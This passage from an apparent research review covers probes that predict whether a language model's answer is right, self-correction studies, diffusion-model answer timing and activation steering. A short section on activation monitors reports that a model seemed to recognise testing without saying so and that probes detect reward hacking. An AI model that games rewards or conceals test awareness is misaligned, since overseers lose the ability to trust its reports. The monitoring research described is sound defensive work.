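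On new questions of the kind they were trained on, the probes usually had an AUROC above 0.7, and it passed 0.9 for a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME contest problems. Their estimated probabilities were fairly well calibrated. But the probes didn't always work on other kinds of question. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a probe trained on MATH, a set of competition problems, had an AUROC of 0.84 on MATH and 0.83 on school mathematics, but only 0.63 on logic puzzles. On AIME problems its AUROC was 0.76, but its probabilities were off by an average of 28 percentage points.

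The researchers used this Llama model's probe for early exit, stopping the model once the probe gave an answer at least an 85% chance of being right. This saved about 24% of the tokens and barely changed accuracy (88.2%, compared with 88.6%). They conclude that the models encode whether their answers are right but don't use this information efficiently. They tested when to stop, but didn't try to correct answers with low probe scores.

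Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, object that Zhang and colleagues left out unfinished traces. A model that never reaches an answer has failed, and excluding these failures can make a detector look better than it is. When Nwadike and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter model on AIME problems, 56.7% of its traces exceeded 10,000 tokens, the limit in the early-exit experiment.

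That experiment used the easier MATH problems, though, and trained and scored its probes only on traces within a 30,000-token limit. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the data still included 491 of the 500 MATH test questions and all 30 from AIME, so the missing traces probably had little effect on this model's probe scores. Nwadike and colleagues also point out that the models may have seen MATH during training, so a probe could partly be detecting memorised answers.

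### Four tokens into the reasoning

*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) reports that after Qwen3-8B had written only four tokens of reasoning, a probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.84 whether its answer would be right. The test used 1,500 MATH problems, half easy and half hard. David interprets this result as an early internal self-assessment.

Difficulty could explain much of that score. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so about 73% of its right answers came from the easy half and 82% of its wrong answers from the hard half. For a detector that knew only which half a problem came from, AUROC would be the average of these two shares:

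(0.73 + 0.82)/2 ≈ 0.77

This detector would score 0.77 without using any of the reasoning. David's probe scored 0.77 on the easier half of the problems and 0.72 on the harder half, but difficulty still varied within each half.

The labels are also doubtful because David capped every run at 512 tokens. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, warns that a reasoning model cut off before it answers scores zero even if it was about to answer correctly. At the cap, 566 runs were still unfinished. If they were labeled wrong, they made up most of the roughly 620 failures, and the probe was partly predicting which problems needed more than 512 tokens.

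### The attempt or the question?

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, sets out how to separate the two. AUROC compares right attempts with wrong ones in pairs, and the two attempts in a pair may be at the same question or at different ones, so

pooled AUROC = *λ* · AUROC(within questions) + (1 − *λ*) · AUROC(between questions)

where *λ* is the share of these pairs that come from the same question. A detector that knows only the question gives every attempt at it the same score, so its AUROC within questions is exactly 0.5.

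Suppose a model gets an easy question right nine times out of ten and a hard one right once out of ten. A detector that gives every easy attempt the same high score and every hard attempt the same low score has a pooled AUROC of 0.90, but it can't identify the one failure on the easy question or the one success on the hard question. With a single attempt per question, as in David's study, *λ* is 0, and the AUROC doesn't measure whether the detector can tell right attempts from wrong ones on the same question.

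Bulut reconstructed David's probe using a public collection of 256 attempts at each of 128 MATH problems by a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. After four tokens, the pooled AUROC was 0.849, almost the same as David's. Within the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong attempts, the AUROC was 0.496 (95% confidence interval 0.466 to 0.527). This within-problem AUROC stayed close to chance at all ten points tested, up to 512 tokens. Scoring each attempt only by how often the model solved the same problem on its other attempts gave a pooled AUROC of 0.981.

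Activations contain information about difficulty. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026), simple probes on reasoning models accounted for up to 22–37% of the variation in the difficulty of programming problems, depending on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing every probe with a classifier that sees only features of the prompt, such as its topic and length, and notes that most probing studies omit this check.

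Further tests by Bulut found a small signal about individual attempts, concentrated in three of the 22 problems. In two of these, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model had answered without reasoning. Of everything in the data, these failures look most like premature commitment, and they could be detected from the first four tokens. A probe trained on other problems could find them, but only after Bulut subtracted each problem's average activations, which requires many attempts at the same problem.

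Bulut's result applies to early reasoning on mathematics problems. Zhang and colleagues' probes read activations after the model had reached an answer, and their traces often contained both right and wrong answers to the same question, so Bulut's result doesn't overturn their work. Bulut predicts that their scores would also fall when measured within individual questions, but hasn't tested this.

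A detector of difficulty can still be useful for gating, because models make more errors on hard questions. But it will flag right answers to hard questions and miss wrong answers to questions that look easy, like the car wash question. It can't help choose between attempts at the same question, which is the aim of the method in *Hidden States as Early Signals* (2026). Length is an inconsistent guide too. On one contest problem in that study, wrong attempts averaged 42,500 tokens and right ones averaged 35,300, the reverse of the pattern in Bulut's two problems.

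### Which errors a correctness probe misses

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, sorted wrong answers by whether the model could have recovered. They restarted Qwen3 models from many points in each failed trace and counted how often the new continuations reached the right answer. They then checked which errors a correctness probe had missed. An error counted as missed if the probe, at the end of the reasoning, gave the answer at least a 50% chance of being right. The last column is for the 8-billion-parameter model.

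| Kind of error | When the model could still reach the right answer | Missed by the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Beyond the model's ability | Almost never, even from the start | About 80% |
| Lost at a single step | Until that step, but almost never afterwards | 81% |
| Near miss | At every point tested | 47% |

Errors lost at a single step are the closest match to a wrong commitment, and the probe missed four-fifths of them. It did better on near misses, which another attempt might correct. A probe trained instead on how often the continuations succeeded gave lower scores to errors lost at a single step than to near misses. The activations therefore contain some information about the kind of error, but what a probe detects depends on its training.

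The correctness probe, which reads the model's activations, did only slightly better than a classifier that used 11 features of the written reasoning, such as how often the model backtracked. The probe had an AUROC of 0.81, and the classifier had 0.77. Subhnil and colleagues had decided in advance to require a difference of at least 0.05 as evidence that a probe was using information in the activations, and this difference was smaller.

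They also tried to locate the step at which a trace became unrecoverable. No single probe did this better than a rule that guessed a late step from the trace's length alone, so these probes would be little help in deciding when to interrupt. But the labels were noisy because they came from only 4 to 16 continuations at each point.

### How many alarms are correct

Lowering the detector's threshold would catch more errors but also flag more right answers. How much this matters depends on the base rate, the share of answers that are wrong. Suppose a detector catches 80% of wrong answers and flags 20% of right ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 answers.

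| Answers that are wrong | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (50%) | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| 100 (10%) | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| 10 (1%) | 8 | 198 | 4% |

Suppose 10% of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a detector flags 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. It flags 80 wrong answers and 180 right ones, so only about 31% of its flags are correct. For half its flags to be correct, it could flag no more than about 9% of right answers while still catching 80% of the wrong ones.

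This hypothetical detector is better than many real ones. Its AUROC is about 0.88 if its scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. Under the same assumption, a detector with an AUROC of 0.81 could catch 73% of wrong answers while flagging 27% of right ones. If 10% of answers were wrong, only about 23% of the answers it flagged would be wrong.

A detector with many false alarms can still make an intervention safer. Suppose an intervention repairs 30 of the 100 wrong answers when applied to all 1,000 answers. It can spoil up to 30 of the 900 right ones, or 3.3%, before it lowers accuracy. If it is applied only to the 260 flagged answers, it repairs 24 wrong ones and can spoil up to 24 of the 180 right ones, or 13.3%. Intervening only on flagged answers loses six repairs, but the intervention can spoil right answers at four times the rate before it lowers accuracy.

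This calculation assumes that the intervention affects flagged answers the same way it affects others. But flagged right answers may be low-confidence ones, which would be easier to make wrong. Flagged wrong answers may come from questions too hard for the model, which would make them harder to correct.

### Monitors in real use

Developers are turning to monitors that read activations, mainly to catch misconduct. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic wants them because monitors that read only a model's output and written reasoning may miss more as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy activation monitors.

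*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool made of two language models. One describes an activation in words, and the other is trained to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The two are trained together to make the rebuilt activation match the original. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the tool revealed cases in which the model seemed to recognise that it was being tested but didn't say so. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly require the descriptions to be true, so the researchers checked these findings with other methods.

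Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that probes can detect reward hacking (earning a high score by cheating) in real time and at scale. According to Goodfire, a clear internal signal accompanies the cheating, but an honest mistake may have no such signal. If a model recommends walking to the car wash because it overlooked that the car has to be there, a monitor may have nothing to detect.

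## Second looks, delays and prompts: answers repaired and answers spoiled

An intervention applied to every answer needs no detector. The simplest is to ask the model to review its answer and then give a final one. This is called intrinsic self-correction when the model gets no new facts, tools or hints about whether it was right. Doctors do much the same in deliberate reflection. After the review, an answer may have gone from wrong to right, gone from right to wrong, stayed right or stayed wrong.

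### The claim that models cannot correct themselves

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, criticise the answer and then answer again. Earlier studies that reported large gains from this procedure had used the answer key to decide when to stop, so the model never reconsidered a correct answer. The table shows accuracy with and without the answer key on school mathematics (GSM8K) and multiple-choice questions about common sense.

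| Model and task | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Reviews guided by the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

With the answer key, the share of spoiled answers, *h*, is zero, and GPT-3.5 gained 8.4 points in mathematics by repairing about 35% of its wrong answers. Without the key, it spoiled more answers than it repaired. The collapse on common-sense questions probably came from the instruction to look for problems, because the wrong options often sound plausible and the model switched to one of them.

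Huang and colleagues also raised two objections that apply to any study of second looks. First, the request for a revision sometimes contains better instructions than the original question did. When they moved those instructions into the first prompt on one writing task, the first score rose to 81.8, and a second look then lowered it to 75.1. Second, a review uses several model calls, and a developer could instead use those calls to generate independent answers and choose the most common one. With nine responses per mathematics problem, this kind of vote was right 88.2% of the time, compared with 83.0% for a debate between copies of the model.

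The 2023 claim no longer holds in general. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) let models write the first 100 tokens of a solution, had another model plant an error there, such as a misplaced decimal point, and let the original model continue. On GSM8K, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 still reached the right answer 89% of the time, compared with 96% without the planted error. Llama 3.3 70B, which its developers had not trained to reason at length, fell from 96% to 43%, and the small Command R7B fell from 88% to 11%. Planted errors may be easier to notice than a model's own mistakes, but these results show that GPT-3.5's failure in 2023 does not apply to all language models.

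### Four outcomes on easy and hard checks

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tried to find tasks on which a second look should work. Their main example is SAT, a type of logic problem in which the model receives a list of clauses, such as "A is true or B is false", and has to choose values that make every clause true. Finding such values can take a long search, but checking them takes one pass through the list.

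They compared 234 of these problems with difficult reasoning questions from BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), 400 of them multiple-choice. The model revised its SAT answers directly, but wrote a critique before revising its BBEH answers. The figures are percentages of all answers.

| Task and model | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Both right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, Mistral Large | 32.5 | 2.1 | 32.5 | 32.9 |
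| SAT, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9 | 0.0 | 75.6 | 6.4 |
| SAT, DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.5 | 0.4 | 78.2 | 6.8 |
| SAT, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 22.6 | 0.4 | 60.3 | 16.7 |
| SAT, Gemini 3 Pro | 3.0 | 0.0 | 97.0 | 0.0 |
| BBEH choice, Mistral Large | 8.5 | 9.75 | 18.0 | 63.75 |
| BBEH choice, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.75 | 13.25 | 21.75 | 52.25 |
| BBEH choice, DeepSeek V3.1 | 7.0 | 3.25 | 35.75 | 54.0 |
| BBEH choice, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 15.5 | 9.75 | 32.25 | 42.5 |
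| BBEH choice, Gemini 3 Pro | 4.0 | 2.93 | 81.07 | 12.0 |

On SAT, no model changed more than 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong. For Mistral Large, which started with few right answers, that was about 6% of its initially right answers. On BBEH, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer from wrong to right on 51 questions and from right to wrong on 53.

The accounting formula, *e*·*f* − (1 − *e*)·*h*, shows how differently the same model behaved on the two tasks. On SAT, Haiku's first answer was wrong in 57 of 234 cases, and it repaired 42 of them:

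0.244 × 0.737 − 0.756 × 0 = +0.180, or 18 points

On BBEH, its first answer was wrong in 260 of 400 cases. It repaired 51 of these and spoiled 53 of the 140 right answers:

0.65 × 0.196 − 0.35 × 0.379 = −0.005, or half a point lost

Haiku was about twice as likely to abandon a right answer on BBEH as to correct a wrong one. Accuracy barely changed only because Haiku started with nearly twice as many wrong answers as right ones. On a set of questions where it started at 80% accuracy, the same rates would lower its accuracy by about 26 points.

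A small net gain can also come from something close to fresh guessing. Stav and colleagues ran the same test on 200 multiple-choice questions from the expert-level Humanity's Last Exam. Haiku rose from 11% to 13.5%, but it spoiled 17 of its 22 right answers and repaired 22 of the 178 wrong ones. Whether its second answer was right had little to do with whether the first was. DeepSeek V3.1 had a significant gain on these questions, from 13.5% to 20%, and still lost 17 of its 27 right answers.

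Lucky guesses are less likely on open-ended questions, so DeepSeek's results on the open-ended part of BBEH are better evidence that it was finding real mistakes. It repaired 14.1% of all answers and spoiled 2.4%. Haiku repaired 9.9% and spoiled 6.8%.

To see what the tasks that improved had in common, Stav and colleagues had two language models score 23 BBEH tasks on how easy the answers are to check and how much reasoning the task needs. Tasks that scored higher on either measure tended to gain more (correlations of 0.65 and 0.54). Logic-grid puzzles gained 16 points on average, while film recommendations, which scored low on both measures, lost four. One exception was matching brackets, which had the most checkable answers but gained only three points.

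The two objections from 2023 still apply to the SAT result. The review prompt told the model to go through the clauses one by one, and the first prompt didn't. Stav and colleagues say they made sure the review added no new task information, but that instruction might have improved the first answer too. They also didn't compare a second look with a vote among several independent answers.

In Codenames, a word game where no answer is plainly right, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to some words and away from others. Haiku replaced its clue in 98.7% of turns and scored worse. But Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite replaced 85% of its clues and scored better, so frequent changes aren't harmful in themselves.

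### How the request changes the result

Most answers can't be checked easily. Zhang found that a second look lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, a test of causal inference.

Zhang then gave 11 models the same BoolQ questions and the same first answers, and varied only the request to reconsider. All five wordings lowered average accuracy. A neutral request lowered it least. Compared with that request, wordings that pushed harder for a change spoiled more additional answers than they repaired. Prompts that urge a model to doubt itself therefore have a downside, as the medical safety prompt did for Grok 3.

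More capable models may also have errors that are harder to repair. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5, with 66% accuracy on 500 harder school-mathematics problems, corrected 26.8% of its errors, while a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy corrected 16.7%. Li attributes the difference to stronger models making fewer but "deeper" errors. But the DeepSeek model made only about 30 errors and corrected about five, so the difference could easily be chance. All the models did worse when they were told where their error was, which is surprising if finding the error is the main obstacle. Even if a strong model's errors are no deeper, it has few to repair. The DeepSeek model would cancel its gain by changing about 1.1% of its right answers to wrong ones.

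### The same error in someone else's words

A model that fails to correct an error may lack the knowledge to do so, or it may have the knowledge and not use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these cases by showing models the same error in two places. In one version, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the model's own reply begins with "The answer is 3", and the model continues from there. Llama corrected the user's error at length but generated nothing further when the error was in its own reply.

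Tsui measured the gap as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's own text) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's text)

A value of 0 means the model recovers equally often whether the error is in the user's message or its own reply, and 1 means it never recovers from an error in its own reply. The 14 models not trained to reason at length averaged 0.645 across trivial questions, school mathematics with planted errors, and real mistakes from other models' solutions. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.971 on the school mathematics, which means that for every 100 problems it got right when the error was in the user's message, it got about three right when the error was in its own reply.

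Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With its thinking mode off, Qwen3-14B recovered from 12% of errors in its own text, and from 87% when Tsui added "Wait". With thinking mode on, it recovered from 84%. Reasoning models in general had little or no blind spot.

Tsui attributes the difference to training data. People write and prefer polished answers, so typical examples used to teach models to follow instructions contain no phrases such as "wait" or "however, that's wrong", whereas the text used to train reasoning models contains many. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning examples that included corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%, even though over 98% of the examples weren't about mathematics. Part of what has changed since 2023 is that developers now train models on text in which a writer notices a mistake and goes back to correct it.

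The result is a limited guide to fixing premature commitments because every item in the benchmark contains an error, so it can't show how often "Wait" spoils a right answer. The planted errors are also much easier to correct than the models' own. When Tsui took errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3–10.8%. A model that is right 90% of the time would gain nothing overall from repairs at that rate if the same trick spoiled 0.5–1.2% of its right answers.

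### Models that can write the answer first

The models discussed so far write from left to right, so an intervention can come after the answer or in the middle of the reasoning. A diffusion language model instead starts with a row of blank positions, called a canvas, and fills them over many steps. At each step it predicts a token for every blank and keeps only the predictions it is most confident about. In the usual set-up, a kept token never changes, so the final answer at the bottom can become fixed while most of the reasoning above it is still blank. The model then fills in the reasoning around that answer. Researchers can detect this commitment by recording the step at which the answer became permanent, without using a probe or forcing an answer.

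Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding*, used early answers to save time. Among the GSM8K problems that LLaDA-8B eventually got right, its leading prediction matched the correct answer within the first half of the steps in 24% of cases, and in 97% when the model chose at random which tokens to keep. Their method fills in all the remaining tokens once the leading prediction is far enough ahead of the runner-up, which cut the number of steps by up to a factor of 3.4 with little loss of accuracy. But a first match doesn't mean that the prediction had stopped changing, and because the percentages leave out problems the model got wrong, they don't measure how often it settles early on a wrong answer.

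In *Answer First, Reason Later*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) call a response answer-first if its answer becomes permanent before the median token of the reasoning printed above it. On competition mathematics with a canvas of 512 positions, 74% of LLaDA-8B's responses were answer-first. On GSM8K, adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, which is meant to produce reasoning before the answer, raised the share from 16% to 25%.

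They then restricted the model to keeping tokens within 16 positions of the leftmost blank, which makes it write roughly from left to right. Accuracy on 1,069 GSM8K questions rose from 76.9% to 82.5% without the step-by-step instruction and from 74.3% to 83.2% with it. Without the instruction, the restriction corrected 59.5% of the answer-first errors but only 16.4% of the others. This fits the idea that answering early caused those errors, but they might have been easier to correct for some other reason.

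### Holding back one token

To test the effect of the answer's timing directly, Yeom and colleagues turned 640 GSM8K questions into four-option questions and reserved one position on the canvas for the answer letter. They kept that position blank until step 140, about halfway through, while letting the model fill the rest. For comparison, they held back a reasoning token that would otherwise have become permanent at almost the same time as the answer. The last two columns show the share of wrong answers that delaying the answer repaired and the share of right ones that it spoiled, calculated from the published counts.

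| Model | No delay | Reasoning token delayed | Answer delayed | *f* | *h* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 86.7% | 87.5% | 90.0% | 34% | 1.4% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% | 38% | 1.9% |
| Dream-7B | 55.3% | 55.8% | 69.7% | 40% | 6.5% |

Delaying the answer helped more than delaying the reasoning token in all three models, and the share of spoiled answers was far lower than in most of the second looks. One likely reason is that the model doesn't have to find fault with an answer or abandon one it has already given. If it would have chosen the right letter early, it can usually still choose it later, with more of the reasoning available.

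But the reserved position made the models settle unusually early. LLaDA-8B fixed its answer after 2% of the steps, compared with 23% in ordinary competition mathematics. The experiment shows that the delay helps when the format leads models to answer early, and the gain may be smaller with other formats. The answer might also matter only because it is a token that strongly influences the rest of the text, and Yeom and colleagues suggest delaying other influential tokens to check.

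Delaying the answer with the left-to-right restriction helped little when the model already wrote its reasoning first. LLaDA-8B gained 9.3 points on competition mathematics with a canvas of 256 positions, 8.1 with 512 and only 0.4 with 1,024. Without the restriction, it wrote most of its reasoning after the answer on a short canvas, too late to change the result, but almost all of it before the answer on the longest one. Dream-7B also wrote little after the answer on the longest canvas but still gained 5.3 points, mostly because 54 of its unrestricted responses had filled the canvas and were all wrong.

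The restriction didn't measurably help with computer programs, in which the answer isn't a separate token at the end. It also made no difference when the prompt asked for only the answer, since there was no reasoning to wait for.

### Interrupting a model that is still reasoning

In ordinary left-to-right models, an interruption can stop the reasoning, hurry it or add something to it. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) tried all three on mathematics and programming problems, at points from 10% to 90% of the way through the reasoning. They mainly tested Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-20b and Magistral Small.

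When they stopped the reasoning outright, accuracy was generally lower the earlier they stopped it. Many models, like those Nguyen and colleagues tested, kept reasoning in the space for the answer, which made some answers up to ten times longer. In a few cases, such as Magistral on programming, stopping late gave slightly better results than not stopping.

Asking models to answer faster did little harm on easy problems, but it lowered accuracy by up to 30% on contest mathematics and programming. This was largely because the models sometimes dropped their reasoning within a few tokens and gave a wrong answer, which Wu and colleagues call panic. The request caused models to commit prematurely when they had been about to continue reasoning.

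Adding information is closest to the case of the doctor who receives a late test result. The researchers changed a condition in each problem, let the model start on the altered version and then inserted a correction that restored the original. In one programming problem, for example, the altered version had scores from 0 to *y*, and the correction changed the range to 1 to *y*. The model could get the right answer only by using the correction.

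Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the correction came late. Models often noticed it, reread the original problem, decided that the correction was wrong and continued as before. Wu and colleagues call this self-doubt, although the models were doubting the correction. It looks like anchoring, but the models had some reason for suspicion, because the correction contradicted the question and appeared in the middle of their own reasoning. The initial instructions had, however, warned them to expect updates.

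After the correction, the researchers added a few sentences in the model's own voice, to the effect that it had received an update, had verified that the update came from the user and needed to revise its reasoning. This removed the loss on the two easier sets of mathematics problems and reduced it on contest mathematics and programming. Putting the correction in a new user message also worked better than inserting it without explanation, though usually not as well as the added sentences. Tsui's models also responded differently to the same words depending on who appeared to have written them.

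Wu and colleagues report accuracy but not how many answers each interruption repaired or spoiled. All their updates were also true and necessary, so a model that accepts every correction would do well on this test, even though it would do badly with a user who is wrong.

### Borrowing a few tokens from a stronger model

Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, intervened at single tokens. A small model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, wrote the solution, and a larger reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, took over for one token at a time wherever the two disagreed strongly. At each position *t*, they measured disagreement by the cross-entropy

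*s*ₜ = −Σ *p*ₛ(*y*) log *p*ₗ(*y*)

which sums over every possible next token *y*, with *p*ₛ and *p*ₗ standing for the probabilities from the small and the large model. The score is high when the small model favours tokens that the large one thinks unlikely. The large model stepped in only if the score passed a fixed threshold and also stood out from the previous 64 positions.

The strongest disagreements came early, most often about 5% of the way through a solution. Many were at words that set the solution's direction, such as "first", "but" or "wait". Among the tokens the researchers could classify, such words made up 1.9% of those in the small model's own solutions but 33% of those the large model supplied. In a problem about goals in a football match, the small model misread an ambiguous sentence and ended up repeating itself. With the large model's help, it stopped at that sentence, checked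 what the sentence referred to and got the right total.

When the large model supplied about 13% of the tokens, average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems rose from 13.0% to 52.4%. Shen and colleagues also counted the changes on 400 problems, giving the model eight attempts at each and counting a problem as solved if any attempt was right. Before the intervention, the small model solved 188 problems and failed 212. The intervention repaired 152 of the failures (72%) and spoiled 3 of the successes (1.6%). The count of spoiled problems understates the damage, because a problem that went from seven right attempts to one would count as unchanged.

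Accuracy reached 29.1% when the large model supplied only 4% of the tokens, at the points of disagreement. It was lower when the large model supplied a random quarter of the tokens (26.4%) or a block of about the same size at the start (25.7%). But the gain also depended on the large model's knowledge. It solves 78.1% of these problems alone, so its choices brought in knowledge that the small model lacked. The experiment doesn't show that the small model could have corrected itself at those points.

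In one variant, the researchers used only the small model's uncertainty to decide when it should get help from the large model. With help on about 8% of tokens, accuracy was 65.8%. The small model's probabilities were therefore a good guide to where it needed help, even though it couldn't provide that help itself. The original method was less successful on 50 graduate-level science questions. Replacing 1% of the tokens gave slightly lower accuracy than no help (18.8%, compared with 22.5%), and replacing 5% gave 37.1%, far below the large model's 63.2%.

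### When a second look is worth taking

The interventions with clear net gains gave the model something it hadn't used the first time, such as an easy way to check its answer, more reasoning before it had to choose, or a better model's judgement. A bare request to reconsider adds none of these, and its effect depends heavily on how many of the model's first answers were right and how readily the model changes its answers.

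If a model's mistakes are recognisable from its first answer, a developer can spoil fewer correct answers by gating, which means asking for a revision only when the first answer seems wrong. Zhang trained classifiers to make this decision using signals such as the model's confidence in its first answer. The table compares this gate with revising no answers and with revising every answer.

| Model and task | Keep all | Revise all | Gate |
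|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

The gate made a second look helpful rather than harmful for Qwen2.5-7B. It added almost nothing for Llama, because revising every answer already worked well, and it prevented any improvement for Qwen3-Coder. A gate trained to avoid spoiling answers can also block repairs, so it should be compared with both revising every answer and revising none.

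Zhang also chose the most promising of the three policies for each combination of model and task. In 10 of the 82 combinations, the chosen policy still did worse than keeping every first answer. Zhang calls the gating results exploratory because the surviving records aren't enough to confirm that every gate was tested on questions that weren't used to build it.

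## Changing activations to undo a commitment

A model asked to reconsider its answer may find faults that aren't there. Researchers can instead change the model's activations while it runs, without changing the text. To correct errors this way, they need a direction along which activations lie further when the answer is going to be right, and pushing activations along that direction must make right answers more likely.

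An activation can predict an outcome even if changing that activation wouldn't change the outcome. A high D-dimer level predicts a clot, but filtering D-dimer out of the blood would improve the test result and leave the clot in place. Similarly, a probe that predicts right answers may detect only that a question is easy.

Correctness is also harder to steer than most properties. Cox and colleagues changed many answers by pushing activations along a yes-or-no direction, but "yes" is right for some questions and wrong for others. A fixed vector contains nothing about the question, so it could help only if the model already has the information it needs and the vector makes the model use it. Making a model more settled isn't enough either, because it can reinforce a wrong interpretation, as Mehta and Datta warn about their commitment prompt.

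### An arithmetic game with dead ends

Nwadike and colleagues searched for a correctness direction in a model with only 3 million parameters, which they trained from scratch on a game called ChainSearch. The player receives six numbers and a target between 100 and 999, and combines the numbers two at a time by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing. Each result replaces the two numbers that produced it.

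Suppose the numbers are 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75, and the target is 425. Multiplying 6 by 75 gives 450, which leads to a dead end. The model has to write a marker for going back, restore the six numbers and try something else, such as 10 × 50 = 500 followed by 500 − 75 = 425. It finishes by writing out the whole expression.

In this game, a computer can work out after every move whether the target can still be reached. The researchers could therefore label each step by whether the model could still succeed without going back and by whether its final expression would be right.

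The model solved 71% of 9,000 test problems. From early in the reasoning, probes predicted better than chance whether the final expression would be correct, and their AUROC reached about 0.94 by the end. Part of that late score may be trivial, because by then the target either has or hasn't appeared among the numbers, and the probe may simply detect whether it has.

Nwadike and colleagues built steering vectors in three ways:

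1. They used the weights of a trained probe as the direction.
2. They subtracted the average activations of wrong cases from those of right cases.
3. They froze the model and adjusted the vector itself until adding it made a correct final expression as probable as possible.

The third method is the most direct because it searches for a vector that has the desired effect, rather than assuming that a predictive direction will have it. The researchers first added the vectors at attention heads, the units that make up each layer's attention component. They compared each setting with ordinary runs on the same 256 problems.

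| Vector | Repaired | Spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 5 | 4 | +1 |
| Direct optimisation | 5 | 3 | +2 |
| Probe weights, at all 22 heads | 3 | 7 | −4 |

No attention-head setting in this comparison repaired more than five answers. If the model failed about 29% of these problems, as it did in the larger test, five repairs would be about 7% of its errors. Changing the number of heads, reversing the vector or moving it to other parts of the model gave no consistent benefit.

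The researchers also varied how often they steered, this time on 512 problems. They steered once before the first calculation, before every calculation, or at further points after each new or restored set of numbers. More frequent steering changed more answers, but most of the additional changes turned correct answers into wrong ones.

These tests could have missed a small benefit. With three correct answers made wrong and five wrong answers corrected, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 1.4 percentage points to a gain of about 2.9. The published comparison of steering strengths used only 16 problems per setting, which is too few to find the best strength reliably. But the researchers tested 236 conditions, and a large benefit should have appeared in some of them.

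### Whether the result holds in larger models

Nwadike and colleagues chose a tiny model so they could control all its training data, steer at many places and optimise vectors directly. Controlling the data ensured that the model hadn't memorised the test problems. But the model has only four layers and was built for one game, so when it reaches a dead end, it may have no better move for a vector to bring out. A larger model often has several ways to solve a problem, and more knowledge than it uses.

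Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tested whether steering could correct wrong answers to medical exam questions. Llama-3.1-8B answered each question ten times. If at least six answers were right, Liu labeled the wrong ones "overthinking", without claiming that overthinking caused them. Since the model could evidently answer these questions, steering should have had a good chance of correcting the errors.

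A probe distinguished these errors from right answers with 81.5% accuracy. Liu tried to correct the errors by steering, using 29 combinations of vector, layer and strength on a test of 1,273 questions, but none gave a reliable gain. In three conditions that Liu examined closely, steering changed 38–56% of the answers, and with two kinds of vector it made two to nearly four times as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right. Pushing activations along a direction shared by right answers in general lowered accuracy by 12.1 percentage points.

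Liu's explanation is that the direction marking these errors overlaps heavily with directions the model uses to answer medical questions in general, so pushing along it also disrupts processing that was working. Removing the direction corrected 131 answers and made 177 wrong, while removing random directions made almost no difference on average. Faulty code can't explain the failure, because steering did work with a direction for refusing requests, which overlaps very little with the others.

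Liu got better results by training a small network to adjust each activation according to its content, instead of making the same adjustment every time with a fixed vector. This corrected 140 wrong answers and made 104 correct answers wrong, a gain of 2.8 points. For comparison, asking the model to criticise and refine its answer corrected 133 and made 208 wrong, while taking the most common of ten answers gained 7.4 points but took ten times the computation.

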